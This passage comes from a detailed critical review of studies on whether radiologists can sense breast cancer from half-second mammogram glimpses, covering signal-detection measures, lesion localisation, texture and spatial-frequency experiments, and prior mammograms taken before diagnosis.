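Part of the explanation may be that "about 1" is a loose summary. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, put the 2013 d′ at about 0.7 for 250 ms exposures and about 1 for two-second exposures. Wolfe and colleagues, two of whom ran the experiment, later put the figure at about 1.4. That would correspond to an AUC of 0.84, and it is the hardest figure to reconcile with the rest.

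Another part probably lies in how people use a slider. Semizer, Michel and colleagues (2018), in *Texture as a Diagnostic Signal in Mammograms*, gave radiologists a similar task with 500 ms exposures and found that the ratings tended to fall into two clusters. The readers seem to have been giving something close to a yes or a no. The d′ from 2013 depends only on which side of 50 a rating falls, while the AUC depends on the order of all the ratings, so it suffers if the order within each cluster is mostly noise. For a reader who gives only two answers, with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

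AUC = (1 + H − F) ÷ 2

An unbiased reader with a d′ of 0.7 has 64% hits and 36% false alarms, which gives an AUC of 0.64, matching the figure for 250 ms. With a d′ of 1, the formula gives 0.69 for an unbiased reader and 0.65 for a strict one with 42% hits and 12% false alarms. The gap could therefore close if readers had a somewhat lower d′ and used the slider as a yes-or-no answer, though the 2013 results do not show this directly. The bell-curve assumption may also be wrong, as the bent curves in Raat's study suggested.

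The AUC is the safer measure of the effect's size because it does not depend on that assumption or on the choice of 50 as the cut-off. If shown one abnormal and one normal case for a second or less each, these radiologists would have rated the abnormal one higher about 65% of the time.

### What the clicks showed in 2013

For images that a reader had correctly rated as abnormal, the experimenters counted a click as correct if it fell inside an outline drawn around the abnormality. Chance was the average share of the tissue inside the outline, which is how often a random click would land there. The radiologists clicked correctly 15% of the time and the cytologists 16%, and neither figure differed significantly from chance. Clicks were no more accurate when readers were confident, although they should have been if the confidence came from glimpsing the lesion.

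The experimenters concluded from this that the readers were responding to a global signal that was not enough by itself to locate the lesion. In a later study, published in 2016, the same group showed readers images of single breasts for 500 ms. The readers had a d′ of 1.16 for detection, but their clicks to locate the lesion were again not significantly more accurate than chance (6%).

The cytologists' result is easier to interpret than the radiologists'. Abnormal cells covered 19% of the picture, so a random click would land on them about 19% of the time, and the cytologists succeeded 16% of the time. The result is also evidence against the idea that they detected abnormalities by quickly sampling a few places. A person who attends to five random places on such a slide has about a 65% chance of landing on abnormal cells at least once, which could produce a respectable detection score. But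 someone who detected the abnormality that way should have been able to click on it.

The radiologists' score of 15% is surprisingly high for random clicking. Carrigan and colleagues calculated a chance level of 4.4% for images of single breasts with masses averaging 27 mm across. The lesions in the 2013 study were smaller and the images showed two breasts, so random clicks should have hit them even less often. The 2013 experimenters may have drawn generous outlines, especially around architectural distortions, which have no clear edge. If they did not, their chance level was too high, and the radiologists knew something about where the lesions were.

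The test was also small. Fifteen radiologists with 50 abnormal images each made at most 750 relevant clicks, and only those on correctly rated images counted. If a reader rated 30 of the 50 as abnormal, 15% of those 30 would be four or five correct clicks. Carrigan and colleagues object that a non-significant difference from chance is not evidence that the readers lacked location information. To support that claim, they recommend a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the two hypotheses. They read a value below 0.3 as support for "no information", a value near 1 as uninformative and a value above 3 as support for "some information". The 2013 study did not report a Bayes factor.

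Even a convincing null result would leave other explanations open. A reader may have known where the lesion was but lost the exact spot while moving a mouse over an empty outline. A reader may also have reacted to a harmless structure in an image that happened to contain a real lesion, or guessed "abnormal" correctly.

### Carrigan's test with single masses

Carrigan and colleagues designed their experiment to deal with these alternatives. They recruited twelve readers with an average of 22 years' experience, nearly all from the public screening service in New South Wales. Each reader saw 160 single-breast mammograms, half of them with exactly one mass. Half of the images showed dense breasts, where the pale tissue makes a mass hard to see, and half showed fatty breasts, where a mass stands out. The images appeared for either 250 ms or one second, followed by visual noise. Readers pressed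 a key for "normal" or "mass" and then clicked on an outline of the breast.

| Breast tissue | Exposure | d′ for detecting a mass | Detected and clicked inside the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty | 250 ms | 2.39 | 34.6% |
| Fatty | 1,000 ms | 2.31 | 55.0% |
| Dense | 250 ms | 0.44 | 10.8% |
| Dense | 1,000 ms | 0.82 | 23.8% |

All four click scores were significantly better than the 4.4% expected by chance. For the dense images, which Carrigan and colleagues consider comparable in difficulty to the 2013 images, the Bayes factor in favour of some location information was 14.7 at 250 ms and about 31,000 at one second. The percentages appear to be shares of all the images with a mass, whether or not the reader detected it (26 of 240 trials gives the 10.8%), so readers must have located a higher share of the masses they did detect.

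Carrigan and colleagues then looked at the clicks that had missed. Many were just outside the mass. On one dense image, three readers had clicked on the same harmless feature, and on another, four had clicked on a prominent lymph node. When the experimenters accepted clicks within a margin around the mass, the score for dense images at 250 ms rose from 10.8% to 20.4%, while the chance level rose to 9.1%.

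Carrigan and colleagues still had to account for lucky guesses. They borrowed a method from a dispute about whether people can sense that a picture has changed before they see what changed, an ability the psychologist Rensink called "mindsight" in 2004. Others replied that observers might report a change on weak evidence but wait for stronger evidence before saying that they saw it. Evans and Wolfe's group pointed out that such a shift in criterion could not by itself lift their readers above chance. In 2014 Howe and Webb calculated how many apparent cases of sensing without seeing should arise from guesses alone.

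The method imagines a reader who detects a mass only when they know where it is, and otherwise guesses. This reader sees A images with a mass and calls Y of them abnormal. The reader also calls a proportion P of the normal images abnormal, which gives the rate of guessing. If K is the number of masses the reader really sees, then

Y = K + P(A − K), so K = (Y − PA) ÷ (1 − P)

The other correct calls, Y − K, are lucky guesses, and their number is P(A − Y) ÷ (1 − P). Multiplying this by Q, the probability that a random click misses, gives the number of detections with a wrong location expected from luck alone. If a reader calls 8 of 20 masses abnormal and has a false-alarm rate of 25%, the reader really sees 4 and guesses 4. With Q at 0.909, about 3.6 of the guesses should come with a wrong click. The formula printed in the paper has Y − PA instead of P(A − Y), so it counts the masses really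 seen, not the guesses. That looks like a misprint, because the paper's results fit the count of guesses better.

Carrigan and colleagues found that, on dense images, readers detected a mass but put it in the wrong place no more often than guessing would produce. On fatty images there may have been more of these errors, but they amounted to only about four trials, too few for a statistical test. Carrigan and colleagues concluded that readers who detect a mass usually have some idea where it is, as Kundel and Nodine's model requires.

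### Weighing the two experiments

Carrigan's experiment shows that experts can learn something about where a mass is from a quarter-second glimpse. The evidence is strong for fatty breasts and for one-second exposures, and weaker for dense breasts at 250 ms. The 4.4% chance level assumes that a reader who does not know the location is equally likely to click anywhere in the breast. But people who are guessing tend to click near the centre of the screen, and the edges of the masses were on average only 2.5 degrees from the centre of an image about 20 degrees wide. Carrigan and colleagues think that the masses varied enough in position to limit this problem. Still, a reader who always guessed near the middle might score above 4.4%, and a score of 10.8% leaves little margin for that bias.

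Lucky guesses cannot explain the 2013 result, however. By the same reasoning, if a radiologist with a d′ of 0.7 and no bias knew the location of every lesion they really detected, about two-thirds of their correct calls would come with a correct location. The figure for the 2013 readers was 15%. Two-thirds is probably too high an expectation, since a reader with weak evidence will sometimes choose a harmless lookalike over the real lesion, but the shortfall is still far too big to be luck.

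Imprecise clicking is a better explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from Carrigan's easy images. At 250 ms, readers detected masses in fatty breasts almost as well as they would in an unhurried reading, so they had clearly seen them. Yet they clicked inside the mass on only 35% of those images. Scoring a click only as inside or outside an outline therefore loses much of what a reader knows. *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, a study of people trained to find camouflaged objects, instead measured how far each reported location was from the true one, including after a 50 ms view. The same measure could show how much mammogram readers know about a mass's location, even when they click outside it.

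The two experiments also used different images and tasks. Carrigan and colleagues chose images with one definite mass, sometimes benign, and asked readers to report any mass worth investigating. Evans and Wolfe's group included architectural distortions, where there may be no lump to point to, and asked for a general rating of abnormality. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that their choice of images may have made readers more likely to have location information, and that experts may sense some kinds of disease without locating them.

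At 250 ms, Carrigan's readers were worse at detecting masses in dense breasts (d′ 0.44) than the 2013 radiologists were at detecting a mixture of lesions (d′ 0.7 or more), but when Carrigan's readers clicked on where they thought the masses were, they were more accurate than chance. If the 2013 radiologists had failed to locate lesions only because the images were hard, they should have done at least as well as Carrigan's readers, since their d′ was higher. More likely, the 2013 radiologists were using something in addition to the lesion itself, or the chance level in that study was wrong. Carrigan and colleagues propose a single study with obvious masses, subtle masses and diffuse tissue changes, all scored the same way.

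The better evidence that radiologists can sense an abnormality without locating it comes from images with no visible lesion. The 2016 study also included images of the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other breast, and readers distinguished these from the breasts of healthy women with a d′ of 0.59. In the study by Semizer and colleagues, radiologists had an AUC of 0.65 for small patches of tissue that came from cancerous breasts but showed no lesion. A different group, whose abnormal patches did contain a lesion, reached 0.83. A visible lesion seems to add a good deal to whatever the surrounding tissue provides, so radiologists who glimpse an ordinary mammogram with cancer probably use both.

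## What in the mammogram carries the signal

If radiologists can sense disease in tissue that contains no lesion, that tissue must differ from healthy tissue. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, looked for the difference by removing one possible source of information at a time. They tested 49 breast radiologists in four experiments, all using images from the same 120 pairs of mammograms. Half of the pairs showed a subtle mass or architectural distortion. Each image appeared for 500 ms, and the radiologists rated it as in the earlier glimpse experiments.

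| Radiologists | Type of image | Abnormal images | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Pair of breasts | Both from one woman, one with a lesion | 1.14 |
| 14 | Pair of breasts | One with a lesion, one from a healthy woman | 0.66 |
| 14 | Pair of breasts | One with a lesion, one lesion-free from another patient | 0.40 |
| 15 | Single breast | With a lesion | 1.16 |
| 15 | Single breast | Opposite a breast with a lesion | 0.59 |
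| 9 | Pair, unaltered | One breast with a lesion | 1.06 |
| 9 | Pair, fine detail only | One breast with a lesion | 0.97 |
| 9 | Pair, coarse detail only | One breast with a lesion | 0.26 |
| 11 | Small patch | With a lesion | 1.47 |
| 11 | Small patch | Lesion-free, from the breast with the lesion | 0.33 |
| 11 | Small patch | Lesion-free, from the opposite breast | 0.40 |

### Symmetry between the breasts

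A woman's two breasts usually look roughly alike, and a mismatch is a warning sign that a radiologist might notice at a glance. Evans and colleagues therefore made some pairs from the breasts of two different women, so that these pairs did not match even when both breasts were healthy. Fourteen radiologists saw 20 abnormal pairs of each of the three kinds in the table, 30 normal pairs that each came from one woman, and 30 normal pairs that each came from two women.

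Pairing breasts from different women reduced d′ from 1.14 to 0.66, which is still well above chance. Symmetry may help, but readers can detect the signal without it. The single-breast experiment shows this more clearly, because its readers had no second breast for comparison and still reached a d′ of 1.16.

The third kind of pair is harder to explain. It combined a breast that had a lesion with the lesion-free breast of another cancer patient. If the signal spreads through both breasts, this should have been easier than pairing the lesion with a healthy woman's breast. The single-breast scores allow a rough prediction, because a reader who adds up independent evidence from two breasts should have a d′ equal to the sum of the two separate values divided by √2. That gives 1.24 for an ordinary pair, 0.82 for a lesion paired with a healthy breast, and 1.24 for a lesion paired with another patient's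 opposite breast. The measured values were 1.14, 0.66 and 0.40, so the prediction is reasonable for the first two but about three times the measured value for the last. Every reader saw the same 20 abnormal pairs of that kind, so an unusually hard set could explain the low score, and the difference between 0.66 and 0.40 was not statistically significant. Still, this result fits a widespread signal less well than any other in the paper.

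### Breast density

Density is the obvious candidate for a signal that both breasts share. Dense tissue raises a woman's risk of cancer, and it looks pale on a mammogram, so a radiologist can see it at once. Two radiologists on the research team rated the density of every image from 1 (fatty) to 4 (extremely dense). Evans and colleagues then calculated how well a reader would score by calling every image rated above 2.5 abnormal.

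For ordinary pairs, this strategy gives a d′ of 0.18, compared with the radiologists' 1.14. For the small patches, it gives an AUC between 0.47 and 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The radiologists' abnormality ratings were also almost unrelated to density, with correlations of 0.02 in the experiment with mixed pairs and 0.06 in the one with single breasts.

The case against density as the signal is weaker for the images where it matters most. Density alone gives scores of 0.47 and 0.34 for the two kinds of mismatched pair, and the radiologists did not score significantly higher. Their score for single breasts opposite a cancer was also about what density could produce. For those images, the argument depends on the lack of correlation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove there is no relationship, and that a larger experiment, with the same people rating density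 and abnormality, might find one.

The data support that caution. The two density raters agreed only moderately on the single breasts (r = 0.36), and noisy ratings can hide a real correlation. For the 40 opposite breasts, the correlation was −0.02, but with so few images the margin of error is about ±0.3. Density is therefore unlikely to be the main thing readers respond to, though it could contribute modestly. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe dropped the caveat in 2019 and wrote that the signal is not correlated with density.

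### Fine and coarse detail

Any image can be broken down into overlapping patterns of light and dark stripes. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in each degree of the observer's field of view. At the 57 cm viewing distance used in these experiments, one degree covers about 1 cm of screen. Evans and colleagues made a coarse version of each pair of mammograms by removing everything above 2 cycles per degree, which left only cycles at least 5 mm wide on the screen. They made a fine version by removing everything below 6 cycles per degree, which left only cycles up to about 1.7 mm wide. Nine radiologists in Houston saw the unfiltered, coarse and fine versions in separate blocks.

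The radiologists performed almost as well with the fine version (0.97) as with the unaltered images (1.06), and the difference was not significant. They performed poorly with the coarse version (0.26). This is further evidence against density as the signal, because a blurred mammogram still shows how much pale tissue the breast contains. The radiologists could not reliably locate the lesions in any version, so Evans and colleagues concluded that the signal was the overall texture of the tissue rather than a small detail of the lesion.

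Research on everyday scenes had suggested that people take in coarse information before fine detail. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, describe an experiment in which viewers saw two scenes merged into one picture, one supplying the coarse information and the other the fine. Viewers mostly reported the coarse scene after 30 ms and the fine one after 150 ms. The mammogram result is consistent with this, since 500 ms is long enough to take in both. It shows which kind of information separates abnormal from normal tissue, regardless of which kind viewers take in first.

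Careful reading seems to depend on different information from a brief glance. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred 720 screening examinations by varying amounts and gave them to ten radiologists to read without the half-second limit. Blurring made cancers that appear as calcifications harder to recognise, but it had almost no effect on masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions, which include the kinds of lesion that Evans and colleagues used. Makino and colleagues suspect that radiologists judge such lesions by the bright area inside them, which survives blurring. The set contained only 30 such cancers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

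The same blurring badly impaired neural networks, computer programs trained on examples to recognise cancer on mammograms. The networks relied on fine detail scattered across the image, much of it outside the areas radiologists had marked as suspicious. Makino and colleagues call this detail spurious, because radiologists manage without it and because networks trained on blurred images separated cancers from other cases about as well. But detail can carry real information even if a network can do without it, and the glimpse experiments give some reason to think that fine texture away from a lesion does.

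In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) had 19 radiologists assess the same 60 cases, once from a half-second glimpse and once in the usual way. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 for the 19 cancers and 0.24 for the healthy cases. Larger lesions got higher ratings in the usual reading, but cancers with higher glimpse ratings did not. These results are consistent with two separate sources of information but do not prove it, because noise in single glimpses pushes any such correlation towards zero.

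### Which frequencies matter

Most of the contrast in a natural image is in its coarse patterns, so removing them leaves a faint picture. The 2016 experiment did not adjust for this and may have underestimated the value of fine detail. Raat and Evans later corrected for it by brightening their filtered mammograms and matching their contrast to the originals. Each of 34 radiologists saw an unaltered set and two of four filtered sets. The table gives d′ as estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences between readers.

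| Removed from the image | Radiologists | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 0.72 |
| Below 0.5 cycles per degree | 21 | 0.90 |
| Below 1 cycle per degree | 15 | 0.30 |
| Below 1.5 cycles per degree | 13 | 0.71 |
| Below 2 cycles per degree | 19 | 0.32 |

The improvement at 0.5 cycles per degree was not significant overall and came almost entirely from mammograms taken before any cancer was visible. Raat and Evans suggest that the coarsest patterns hide the signal, perhaps because they include a widespread blur from dense tissue. They place the signal mainly between 0.5 and 1 and between 1.5 and 2 cycles per degree, with a mixture of signal and noise from 1 to 1.5.

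That conclusion conflicts with the 2016 result. The fine images in that experiment contained nothing below 6 cycles per degree, so they lacked both of these bands, yet radiologists scored 0.97 with them. The coarse images kept everything up to 2 cycles per degree, including both bands, and radiologists scored 0.26. The up-and-down pattern in the table is also suspicious, because an image filtered at 1.5 cycles per degree contains strictly less information than one filtered at 1. Different groups of readers saw each filter, and the brightening may have changed how visible the remaining detail was. In both studies, readers could still detect the signal without the coarsest patterns, but the results conflict on which finer patterns carry it.

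### Adding up small patches

In their last experiment, Evans and colleagues cut the mammograms into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each about an eighth of a breast. Eleven radiologists saw 200 patches: 50 centred on a lesion, 50 lesion-free from the same breast, 50 lesion-free from the opposite breast, and 50 from healthy women. They scored a d′ of 1.47 on the patches centred on a lesion, better than the 1.16 for a whole breast, presumably because they did not have to find the lesion. They scored 0.33 on lesion-free patches from the affected breast and 0.40 on those from the opposite breast. This is no real difference, so the signal in lesion-free tissue does not seem to be stronger in the affected breast.

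Could such a weak local signal account for performance with a whole breast? Suppose that a breast consists of eight patches. Each supplies an amount of evidence with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is higher by d′ if the woman has cancer. A reader who adds up the evidence from all eight gets a total whose average is higher by 8d′. If the random errors in the patches are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √8, so

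d′ (whole breast) = 8d′ ÷ √8 = √8 × d′

Multiplying a patch value of 0.33 by √8 (about 2.83) gives 0.93, and multiplying 0.40 gives 1.13. Evans and colleagues put the range at 0.9 to 1.2 and note that this is similar to or somewhat higher than the scores for whole breasts. They argue that if whole-breast scores really are lower than the calculation predicts, the signals in different patches cannot be entirely independent.

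The whole breasts they had in mind contained lesions, however, while the calculation uses only lesion-free tissue. A fairer comparison is with the breast opposite a cancer, where the patches predict 1.13 and the radiologists scored 0.59. If the errors in any two patches have a correlation of ρ, the prediction becomes

d′ (whole breast) = √8 × d′ ÷ √(1 + 7ρ)

and a ρ of about 0.38 brings it down to 0.59. On that reckoning, eight patches are worth only about two independent ones. The estimate is rough. The 99.9% confidence interval for the patch value runs from 0.21 to 0.58, and at the bottom of that range the patches could be fully independent. The shortfall might also come from the reader, who may be unable to combine the whole breast in half a second.

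The signal seems to depend on fine detail, which is a difficulty for the gist account because a reader who must survey the whole breast in one or two fixations would see most of it in poor resolution. Correlation between patches would help to resolve this. If the same abnormal texture runs through all of the tissue, one or two good looks at any part would provide nearly as much information as the whole. The 2016 experiments show that the information is present in many places, but not that radiologists take it in from all of them at once.

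### Predicting the first impression from texture

Another approach is to measure which image properties go with a strong first impression. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, collected half-second ratings of 4,191 single-breast mammograms from 13 readers who had done well in an earlier glimpse experiment. They averaged the ratings for each image to reduce noise, then kept only the highest-rated and lowest-rated quarters of the images.

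A computer calculated 130 statistics for each breast. Twenty describe the distribution of grey levels, including its average, spread and percentiles. The other 110 describe how often one grey level occurs a given distance (1 to 11 pixels) from another. Siviengphanom and colleagues gave these numbers to a random forest, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees. They trained it on nine-tenths of the images at a time and tested it on the rest.

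The program separated high-rated from low-rated images with an AUC of 0.79 across all types of mammogram. Siviengphanom and colleagues also trained a separate model for each type, because a program that had only learned to recognise cancer might do well on a mixed set. The model for healthy women reached 0.82, which shows that texture predicts what radiologists find suspicious even when there is no disease. The lowest result was 0.69, for mammograms with cancer, which had only 71 low-rated images and 545 high-rated ones. All these figures would be lower for a full range of images, because leaving out the middle half of the ratings makes the task easier.

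Five kinds of statistic were the most useful. Four describe the distribution of grey levels: its standard deviation, range, skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how many extreme values it has). The fifth, cluster shade, is roughly the skewness of neighbouring pixels taken together. Siviengphanom and colleagues suggest that a narrow range of grey levels may make a breast look more like cancer.

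Four of these five do not depend on how the tissue is arranged. Shuffling a mammogram's pixels would destroy any texture but leave the range, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis unchanged. These four do depend on how much of the breast is pale and how much is dark, which is close to what density measures. The models included no separate density rating, so they cannot rule out density as the explanation. They also did not account for the machine, although the images came from six manufacturers whose equipment processes brightness differently. The study shows that simple properties of the whole image predict radiologists' first impressions, but not that radiologists use those properties. The most predictive ones are also not obviously the fine detail that the filtering experiments point to.

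### Separating global from local processing

In ordinary reading, any signal from the whole image mixes with whatever the reader notices in particular places. Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, tried to separate the two mathematically, using the shape of the ROC curve. They assumed that a reader sometimes identifies the lesion outright, with probability L, and otherwise relies on a graded overall impression with strength d′. With k again as the threshold, the false-alarm and hit rates are

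F = Φ(−k)

H = L + (1 − L) × Φ(d′ − k)

The graded part produces the usual curved ROC. L raises the left end of the curve, because a reader who has definitely seen a lesion reports it no matter how strict the threshold is.

Park and colleagues recruited 26 people at a radiology congress. Half had at least three years' experience reading medical images, and the other half had little or none. Each person rated 40 mammograms, first after seeing the image for 500 ms and again after seeing it for another 2,500 ms. The experienced group's global component was stronger (a d′ of 0.47 against 0.32) and did not grow measurably with the second look. The local component grew by 0.11 for the experienced group but did not grow for the others. Park and colleagues conclude that global processing is complete within half a second and that viewers use the extra time to find the lesion.

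The effects are small. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, a reader with a global d′ of 0.47 and no local component would catch 48% of the abnormal cases, and a local component (L) of 0.11 would increase that to 54%. The long look always came second, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more time from that of seeing the image again. More seriously, the "normal" images showed benign masses or calcifications rather than healthy breasts, so readers were distinguishing harmless lesions from malignant ones. The "global" component is a feature of the curve's shape, and some of it may reflect a quick, uncertain judgement about a visible lump. The result fits the idea of a fast overall impression followed by local inspection, but provides little evidence about lesion-free tissue.

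### What remains unidentified

Nobody has yet identified the tissue property that radiologists respond to. Evans and colleagues speculate that it may be related to the processes that produce spicules, the thin lines that radiate from some tumours, but they say that testing this would take a larger set of images. All four elimination experiments also used images from the same 60 abnormal and 60 normal cases, so a peculiarity of those cases would appear in every experiment.

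Some peculiarities of the image set would look exactly like a widespread sign of cancer. If the women with cancer were older on average than the healthy women, or if their images came from different machines, both breasts and every patch would show the difference. Evans and colleagues give no ages for the women. Untrained viewers scored at chance, but that does not rule this out, because an experienced radiologist might well recognise an older woman's breast or a particular machine's images without meaning to. Matching the cases on age, density and machine would test this. A more direct test would be to change only one texture statistic in images of healthy tissue and see whether radiologists begin to find them suspicious.

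## Mammograms that show no cancer yet

In the 2016 tests with opposite breasts and small patches, every abnormal image came from a woman who already had cancer somewhere. The strongest claim for the gist account is that experts who see a clear mammogram for half a second can tell, slightly better than chance, whether the woman will be diagnosed with cancer two or three years later.

*Going Beyond Conventional Mammographic Density to Discover Novel Mammogram-Based Predictors* credits John Wolfe (not the Jeremy Wolfe of the glimpse experiments) with showing in the 1970s that the look of a normal mammogram helped to predict who would later get breast cancer. Radiologists did not take up his classification at first, partly because others could not reproduce his measurements. Boyd and Yaffe later built a semi-automatic way to measure density and found, in large screening populations, that women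 whose breasts were dense for their age and body mass went on to have more cancers. The gist account adds that a normal mammogram also holds information about future cancer that is separate from density, and that an expert can pick it up at a glance.

### Two years before diagnosis

An earlier conference report found a small effect when readers saw both breasts, but a mismatch between the two sides could have given them a clue, so Brennan and colleagues showed one breast at a time. Their 23 readers, all certified to read mammograms in Australia or New Zealand, saw each of the 200 images for half a second. All the prior mammograms dated from two years before the diagnosis. Each row of the table compares one group of 40 images with the 40 from healthy women.

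| Images | Median AUC | Lowest and highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Breast opposite a cancer | about 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Priors with signs visible in hindsight | about 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| Priors with no visible signs | 0.555 | 0.45 to 0.67 |

Twenty of the 23 readers had an AUC above 0.5 on the priors with no visible signs (p < 0.001). That p-value is about readers, so another group of radiologists would probably also beat chance on these 80 images. It is harder to tell whether they would do so on images from 80 other women. With 40 images of each kind, one reader's AUC has a standard error of about 0.065, and adding readers does not remove the part of that error that comes from the choice of women.

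A median of 0.555 is so close to chance that one or two strange-looking images might have produced it, so Brennan and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They removed the two priors with the highest average ratings, and readers still scored above chance (p = 0.004). They averaged the ratings of the two best readers, which gave an AUC of 0.71 that did not drop below 0.5 until they had removed the 23 highest-rated of the 40 priors. They also compared the ratings for these priors directly with those for the normal images, and the difference stayed significant until they had removed ten priors.

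So the effect does not come from one or two unusual images. But 0.71 is not a reliable estimate of its size, because the two best readers were those who scored highest on this same comparison (0.674 and 0.652), and choosing them afterwards also selects for luck. On the other hand, removing the highest-rated images from only one group is a harsh test, since removing enough of them would erase any real difference.

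Readers who did well on prior mammograms with no visible signs also tended to do well on visible cancers (r = 0.59). Brennan and colleagues conclude that some radiologists are generally better at gist recognition. But all four comparisons used the same 40 normal images, so a reader who happened to rate those images low scored better on all four. This would produce some correlation even if the abilities were unrelated.

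The percentage of dense tissue was about the same in these priors as in the normal images (p = 0.62). The two best readers' ratings also did not depend on the later tumour's size or its distance from the centre of the screen. They might have if readers were catching an early speck near where they were looking. With 40 images, such a test could easily miss a modest relationship.

"No visible signs" means only that radiologists found none when they reviewed the mammograms later. Some of these women probably already had a small tumour. The readers might therefore have been responding to a lifelong tissue trait that raises risk, as density does, or to a change that spreads through the breast before a tumour forms, or to a trace of a tumour too faint to locate. Any of these would raise the AUC above 0.5.

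Brennan and colleagues cite studies of ordinary screening in which radiologists recalled some women because something felt wrong, although they could not locate a cancer. These women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as women who were not recalled to develop large, aggressive cancers within three to ten years. But the radiologists read the mammograms at their usual pace, so they may have noticed faint local signs rather than the gist.

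### Three years before diagnosis

In 2019 Evans and colleagues tested mammograms from a year earlier still. The images came from 70 women in Bradford, England, half of whom later had a subtle cancer. Readers saw both breasts together for 500 ms. They viewed 58 image pairs taken three years before the cancer was visible and 58 from women who stayed healthy for at least three years. The 58 abnormal pairs came from only 35 women, so many women appeared more than once, and any peculiarity of their breasts counted more than once.

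Three groups of readers saw this set. A fourth saw 50 of the priors mixed with 50 visible cancers and 100 normal images.

| Readers | Number | Visible cancers in the set? | d′ for priors | AUC for priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radiologists | 21 | No | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| UK radiologists | 9 | No | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| UK radiographers trained to read mammograms | 11 | No | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Other US radiologists | 18 | Yes | 0.13 | 0.48 |

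The first three groups did significantly better than chance, and their agreement is the best evidence in the paper. The radiographers had no medical degree but did as well as the radiologists, so the skill seems to depend on practice at looking rather than on medical knowledge. The skill is very small, since an unbiased reader with a d′ of 0.21 would call 54% of the priors and 46% of the normal images abnormal.

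The paper also reports much higher AUCs for the same ratings. One method smooths the ratings and estimates how strongly each one points to a future cancer, giving AUCs of 0.60 to 0.62 for the first three groups. If it makes those estimates from the same images it then uses to score the readers, it will overstate a weak signal. Another method, which fits bell curves of unequal width, gives 0.71 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.83 would mean that readers judged these clear mammograms about as well as Brennan's readers judged visible cancers, and nothing else in the paper supports that. The plain AUC of 0.54 requires the fewest assumptions.

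The paper's introduction understates the need to account for breast density, because readers' abnormality ratings correlated with their own density ratings (0.10 for the American radiologists and 0.26 for the British ones). The direction of the correlation is unclear because the methods section describes a scale from 0 for normal to 100 for abnormal, while the results section describes the reverse and concludes that readers rated dense breasts as slightly more normal. A better check used only the images that a reader had placed in the second-lowest density category. The American radiologists' d′ for these images was 0.24, so they were not simply sorting images by density. In the densest category, they did worse than chance (d′ = −0.28).

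The fourth group's result matters most in practice, because a screening clinic sees visible cancers and clear mammograms in the same batch. These radiologists recognised the visible cancers fairly well (d′ of 0.88) but could not reliably tell the priors from normal images. Evans and colleagues then singled out the six who worked only in breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year. Those six had a d′ of 1.0 for the priors, nearly as high as their 1.14 for visible cancers.

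Evans and colleagues say that this result needs repeating with readers chosen in advance, and there are good reasons to doubt it. If six of the 18 readers averaged 1.0 and the whole group averaged 0.13, the other twelve must have averaged about −0.3, meaning they rated the priors as healthier than the normal images. Readers with no skill at the task would average near zero. The British radiographers also worked only in breast imaging and read an average of 5,550 mammograms a year, yet their d′ was 0.21. Reading volume may well matter. Among the 41 readers in the first three groups, the number of cases read in the past year accounted for about a fifth of the differences in d′, while years of experience accounted for none. But that relationship is much weaker than a jump from −0.3 to 1.0 would suggest.

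Brennan's readers did beat chance with a mixed set. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater experience of Brennan's readers, but the experiments also differed in how old the prior mammograms were and in whether readers saw one breast or two.

### More time to look

Short exposures keep readers from searching for a lesion, but a prior mammogram with no visible signs of cancer contains nothing to find. A longer look might therefore strengthen the gist signal, or weaken it if the first impression fades under closer inspection.

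Raat and colleagues compared 16 radiologists who saw each image for 500 ms with 11 who could look for as long as they liked. They told the second group to go by their "gut feeling" rather than search. This group averaged 5.5 seconds per image, including the time needed to set the slider and confirm the rating.

Averaged over subtle cancers and prior mammograms, d′ was higher without a time limit (p = 0.010), but AUC was not significantly higher (p = 0.20). A direct comparison of the d′ values gave a Bayes factor of only 1.9 in favour of a real difference. Raat and colleagues conclude that extra time neither consistently improved performance nor destroyed the signal.

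The design could not have shown much more than that. The two groups were different people, tested a year apart. The half-second group saw both breasts and the other group saw one, so having less to look at might have cancelled out any benefit from extra time. There were only 20 examples of each kind of abnormal image. The half-second group also saw a separate set of 20 normal images for each kind of abnormal image, while the other group saw one set of 20 for all kinds.

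The priors happened to be less dense than the normal images. Untrained viewers rated the priors as healthier, apparently because they looked less dense and complex. The radiologists still rated them as more abnormal, and Raat and colleagues expect that a balanced set would have produced a larger difference. That is plausible, but the accidental imbalance also shows how easily priors and normal images can differ in ways unrelated to future cancer. Without a time limit, the radiologists responded faster to the priors (4.8 seconds) than to the normal images (5.5 seconds).

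The same accidental difference in density may affect the most encouraging result in this area. When Raat and Evans removed the coarsest patterns from mammograms, the estimated d′ for priors rose by 0.65 and the AUC by 0.13, far more than the whole effect in the 2018 and 2019 experiments. The half-second ratings in the 2021 study came from that same filtering experiment. If its priors were less dense than its normal images, their coarse patterns would have made them look healthier than they were, and the filter would have helped by removing a misleading clue. If the priors and normal images were equally dense, the filter might help much less.

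### What an AUC of 0.55 means for one woman

An AUC of 0.555 means that readers would put a pair of images in the right order about 55 or 56 times in 100. It does not mean that a woman whose image looks suspicious has a 55.5% chance of cancer.

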